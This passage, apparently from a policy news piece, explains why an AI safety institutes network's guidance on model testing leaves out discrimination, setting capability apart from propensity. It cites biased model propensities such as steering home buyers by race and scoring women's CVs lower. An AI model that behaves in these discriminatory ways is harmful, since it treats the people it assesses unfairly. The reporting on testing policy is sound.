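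The shared guidance has mostly left out discrimination because it separates capability, or what a model can do, from propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The July guide largely covers capability and leaves out propensity. Steering home buyers by race and scoring women's CVs two points lower are both propensities. The guide also excludes uplift studies and red teaming, so the network did not single out bias. But the US centre has since published a draft on uplift, and the UK institute has years of published work on red teaming. Neither has produced comparable guidance on testing for discrimination, although the network says it may cover propensity in a future publication.
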